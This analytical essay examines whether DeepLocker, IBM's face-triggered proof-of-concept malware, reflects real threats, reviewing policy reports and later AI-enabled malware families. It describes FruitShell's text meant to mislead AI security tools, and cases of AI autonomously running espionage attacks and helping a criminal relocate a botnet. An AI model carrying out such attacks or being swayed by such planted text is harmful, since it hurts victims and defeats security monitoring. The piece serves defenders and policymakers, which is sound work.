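Police forces and governments may act on policy reports, so it matters whether the reports treat DeepLocker as something attackers could do or as something they are already doing. One of the fullest treatments is *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, published in November 2020 by the security company Trend Micro, the United Nations' crime and justice research institute (UNICRI) and the European Union's police agency (Europol).

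Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol discuss DeepLocker in their chapter on the present state of malicious AI, although the chapter covers research results and proofs of concept as well as crimes. Under the heading "AI Malware", they judge that the use of AI to improve malware is "still in its infancy", and that the attacks are mostly theoretical or the work of security researchers. That was a fair summary in 2020. But they also call the techniques "proof that criminals are already taking steps to broaden the use of AI", which does not follow. DeepLocker shows what three IBM researchers could build, and it would be evidence about criminals only if someone showed that criminals had copied it or were working on something similar.

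The same chapter has better evidence about criminals, drawn from underground forums. Sellers were renting out XEvil, a program that solves CAPTCHA puzzles with a neural network, for about 54 US dollars a week. Others advertised bots that imitate Spotify listeners to inflate a song's play count. One user of a darknet forum asked how to use DeepExploit, a tool that automates break-ins, so at least one published demonstration had attracted some interest. The forum section does not mention DeepLocker and mostly describes cheap automation for fraud and cheating, which has little in common with a tailored attack on one person.

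### How the 2020 report explains DeepLocker

Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol distinguish between uses of AI, in which criminals use AI to help them attack, and abuses, in which they attack somebody else's AI system. DeepLocker is a use, and they correctly describe it as malware with AI embedded in it, but they introduce it as an example of attacks that focus on "subverting existing AI systems". The mistake may come from the word "exploit", because DeepLocker exploits the opacity of a neural network that belongs to the attacker. A policymaker who read only the introductory sentence might respond by protecting companies' AI systems, which would not stop DeepLocker.

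They also write that DeepLocker "uses many attributes" to identify its target, including location, audio and video. IBM suggested most of these as possibilities, but its demonstration used only a face.

Their discussion of defence is stronger, and it partly answers G DATA's objection that existing products would catch the payload once it ran. They accept that an antivirus or firewall rule could do this, but analysts have to write the rule first, and they often learn what to put in it by running a suspicious program on a test machine. DeepLocker would not unlock its payload there, so they would have nothing to base a rule on. This is a problem if the payload is new and behaves in an unfamiliar way. It matters much less for WannaCry, which analysts already knew well, or where a general rule applies, such as G DATA's against sudden mass encryption.

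The chapter therefore uses DeepLocker in three ways. It is a good illustration of how an attacker can benefit from a black box, and a reasonable warning that defenders should prepare for such malware. It does not show that such a threat already exists, and the organisations ran their own searches for evidence of that.

### Two searches that found nothing

The first search covered VirusTotal, an online service that scans uploaded files with many antivirus engines. The team wrote rules to recognise text from popular machine-learning software: TensorFlow with its companion Keras, PyTorch, and RapidMiner. To avoid false alarms, they considered only files that at least two engines had flagged as malicious. Their first attempts still produced several files, all false alarms, and after refining the rules they found nothing.

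The two-engine requirement is sensible, because many harmless programs use these frameworks. But it would also have excluded malware like DeepLocker if it evaded antivirus engines as IBM described. The search could find machine-learning malware only if someone had uploaded it to VirusTotal, it contained recognisable traces of one of the frameworks, and existing antivirus products already detected it.

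The second search was for malware that relies on a cloud AI service instead of running its own model. The team listed the web addresses of AI services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Yandex and others, then looked for connections to them in two Trend Micro databases. One recorded the behaviour of malware the company had analysed, and the other held anonymised reports from its antivirus software. The team again found nothing. They suggested that cloud services might cost attackers too much at scale or make them easier to expose. This search would also have missed DeepLocker, which does not need to contact a server.

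How much an empty search should change anyone's mind depends on how likely it was to succeed. Let p be the probability, before the search, that attackers are using a certain kind of malware, and d the probability that the search would find it if they were. After the search finds nothing, the probability that they are using it is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose p is 20%. If the search had an 80% chance of success, finding nothing lowers p to about 5%. If it had only a 5% chance, finding nothing lowers p to about 19%. These figures are invented, but for DeepLocker both searches were probably close to the second case. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol acknowledge that nobody can prove that malware using machine learning does not exist.

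They also recommended that defenders keep monitoring cloud AI services, because malware that used those services might still emerge. Five years later, Google described such malware.

### Reports that relied less on DeepLocker

Also in November 2020, Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues (2020) took a more sceptical view in *Automating Cyber Attacks*, which does not mention DeepLocker. Writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University, they expected attackers to use machine learning less than many people believed, and only where it offered some unique benefit.

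One reason was that ordinary automation already worked very well. NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack in 2017, caused billions of dollars of damage using a common tool for stealing passwords and a known software flaw. Another reason was that attackers often have to break into a target's network to get the data to train a model on it, and by then they may no longer need the model. Few people also understood both machine learning and hacking.

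The argument about data is weak for DeepLocker, because an attacker can often find photographs of a public figure online. The argument about benefit is stronger, because Buchanan and colleagues note that attackers often confirm they have reached the right machine by its name, files or position in the network. A fixed check can handle all of these, so an attacker who relies on them has little need for a neural network.

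The closest thing to DeepLocker in the CSET report is Emotet, a huge botnet (a network of infected computers that an attacker controls). Some analysts speculated that Emotet used machine learning to recognise honeypots, the decoy machines that defenders set up to study attackers, and avoid infecting them. If they were right, a model helped determine where real malware would run. But the purpose was to avoid researchers rather than to find a particular victim, and Buchanan and colleagues do not suggest that a model's output unlocked Emotet's payload.

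Participants in a 2019 workshop were similarly cautious, according to the National Academies' proceedings, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019). David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University said that AI for finding and weaponizing software flaws was still at the stage of "conceptualization and development". Neither the closing discussion nor the chapter on defensive tools mentions DeepLocker, although the participants argued about black boxes. Wenke Lee of Georgia Tech complained that analysts cannot tell which neurons in a deep network will fire. Lee worried about whether defenders could rely on their own tools, while DeepLocker uses the same difficulty to help an attacker. Brumley also thought that autonomy would affect cybersecurity more than machine learning would, and later developments seem to support that view.

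UNICRI and UNCCT's *Algorithms and Terrorism* (2021) builds on the November 2020 report. Vladimir Voronkov, executive director of UNCCT (the United Nations Counter-Terrorism Centre), called the new report an "early warning". UNICRI and UNCCT write that the earlier work had highlighted ways in which cybercriminals "are already using AI". That fits the CAPTCHA-breaking service and the Spotify bots, but not AI malware, of which both searches had found no examples. UNICRI and UNCCT also polled 27 experts on whether terrorists would make malicious use of AI, and 44% thought it very likely and 56% somewhat likely. Like the 2017 survey of Black Hat attendees, the poll measured expectations rather than attacks.

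### AI malware in 2025 and 2026

More evidence was available by November 2025, when Google's Threat Intelligence Group published its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. The report described five malware families with some AI component and said that attackers had used three of them in real operations.

| Family | What the AI component does | Status according to Google |
|---|---|---|
| PromptSteal | Asks a language model for commands that collect information and documents | Used in real operations |
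| QuietVault | Uses AI tools already on the victim's computer to look for passwords and other secrets | Used in real operations |
| FruitShell | Contains text meant to mislead AI-based security tools | Used in real operations |
| PromptFlux | Asks Google's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's own code | Experimental |
| PromptLock | Has a language model write attack code for ransomware | Experimental |

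PromptSteal is the most important of these, because Google linked it to APT28, a Russian state group that used it against Ukraine. PromptLock is only an academic prototype. None of the five uses a model to recognise a chosen victim or to unlock a hidden payload. In most of them, the model writes code or commands, or searches for files. FruitShell does not use a model and is only designed to fool one.

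PromptSteal and PromptFlux also blur the distinction between AI-aided and AI-embedded attacks, because they need a model while they run but do not contain one. They send requests to a model on someone else's servers, which is the behaviour the second search in 2020 was designed to detect.

*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026) gives a better idea of how common AI-enabled malware is than a count of malware families does. McBroom works for Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. Only 12 of them (3%) had appeared on customers' computers running the company's endpoint protection software. The rest had appeared only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal, and most of the collection was proofs of concept, security tests and researchers' submissions.

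The count includes malware that merely impersonates an AI brand, so the number of samples in which a model does anything during an attack must be smaller than 405. It also covers only malware that was found on the machines of Palo Alto Networks' customers and that somebody has recognised as AI-related. McBroom concludes that the AI component "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes", and that ordinary behavioural detection therefore still works. That may well be true of most of the samples, but it is too strong as a general rule, because in DeepLocker the neural network determines whether the payload executes at all. The summary of the study describes a range from brand impersonation and AI-written code to programs that let a model direct their actions, and does not mention hidden triggers.

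The most elaborate of the recent examples is CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Fetterman (2026) described it in *The Closed Quorum* for Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group. Malware of this kind usually waits for instructions from the attacker's server. CLOSEDQUORUM instead queries up to four commercial language models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini) about what to do next and takes the action that gets the most votes, with DeepSeek's choice breaking ties. The options include stealing data, hiding inside another program and setting itself up to survive a restart, according to Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026). If no model responds, the program waits and tries again later.

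Nobody has confirmed that an attacker has used it. The publicly distributed version contained placeholders instead of working access keys for the models, so Fetterman could not observe the whole system running. But clues in the file led to a developer who had posted on criminal forums about stolen payment cards, which suggests that this was more than an academic exercise.

Like DeepLocker, CLOSEDQUORUM can act without further orders from the attacker, but the two differ in most other ways. DeepLocker is self-contained and looks for one person, while CLOSEDQUORUM needs an internet connection and has no single intended victim. Fetterman could also work out CLOSEDQUORUM's full decision process by reading the program, which DeepLocker was supposed to prevent. According to Decipher, Fetterman noted that relying on commercial models creates new ways to fail, because a provider can refuse a request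 or limit how many it answers.

### Was IBM's forecast right?

Stoecklin had suggested that such attacks might come to light by about 2020 or 2021, but the searches by Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol had found none by then. Malware with some kind of AI in it did appear several years later, so the forecast was right but early if that is what he meant. None of the cases above confirms the narrower forecast that malware would use a neural network to hide its target.

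CSET's analysis helps explain why attackers took a different approach. Buchanan and colleagues had said that their conclusions might change if machine learning became more accessible, and commercial language models have made it more accessible. An attacker can use one without collecting data or training anything, and the same model can write code, choose commands and sort through files. DeepLocker's method still requires new training for each target.

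Someone may also have used the method without anyone noticing. After an attack, investigators might find the payload on the victim's computer but never connect it to a neural network in a video application.

Current methods of looking for AI malware may not detect malware like DeepLocker. Fetterman (2026), in *Introducing CAIRN*, describes the toolkit that led Talos to CLOSEDQUORUM. It searches information about files for traces such as written prompts, access keys, the web addresses of AI providers and software for running language models locally. Fetterman argues that attackers who build AI into malware "inevitably" leave such traces. This is plausible for malware built around language models, but a small network that recognises faces needs no prompt, access key or provider, so it could easily lack these traces.

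Still, there are limits to how long such malware could remain secret. Kaspersky found the encrypted payload in Gauss even though it could not decrypt it. A program like DeepLocker also has to carry encrypted data, and every copy gives someone another chance to find it. A single attack on one person could plausibly go unnoticed for years, but if many attackers used the method in widely distributed applications, an analyst would be much more likely to eventually find a program that nobody could unlock.

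### What worries policymakers in 2026

Recent policy documents focus on AI systems that carry out or speed up attacks, which is a different danger from a model that hides one. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the new urgency to generative models, language models and agents (AI systems that can carry out a series of actions on their own). The National Academies warn that AI is changing cybersecurity faster than society's usual ways of securing digital systems can adapt.

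Policy analysts can now also draw on real incidents. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, analyses an espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic detected and disrupted in 2025. It was apparently the first publicly known case of AI autonomously carrying out multi-step attacks on well-defended targets. Trend Micro described a less ambitious case from 2026, in which a criminal used AI to move a botnet to new servers. The new system was working six minutes after the criminal told the AI to study the move. When the infected computers did not reconnect, the AI found that traffic was also still going to the old server and told the criminal to shut it down.

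In both cases the AI does work that would otherwise take a skilled person's time, which is much closer to the central worry of Brundage and colleagues (2018) than DeepLocker was. The remedies in the National Academies' consultation are correspondingly general. *AI Will Elevate Near Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) lists among them better security practices and software, faster responses to threats, and more sharing of information about threats. Some of these measures would also make it harder to deliver an infected application like DeepLocker's.
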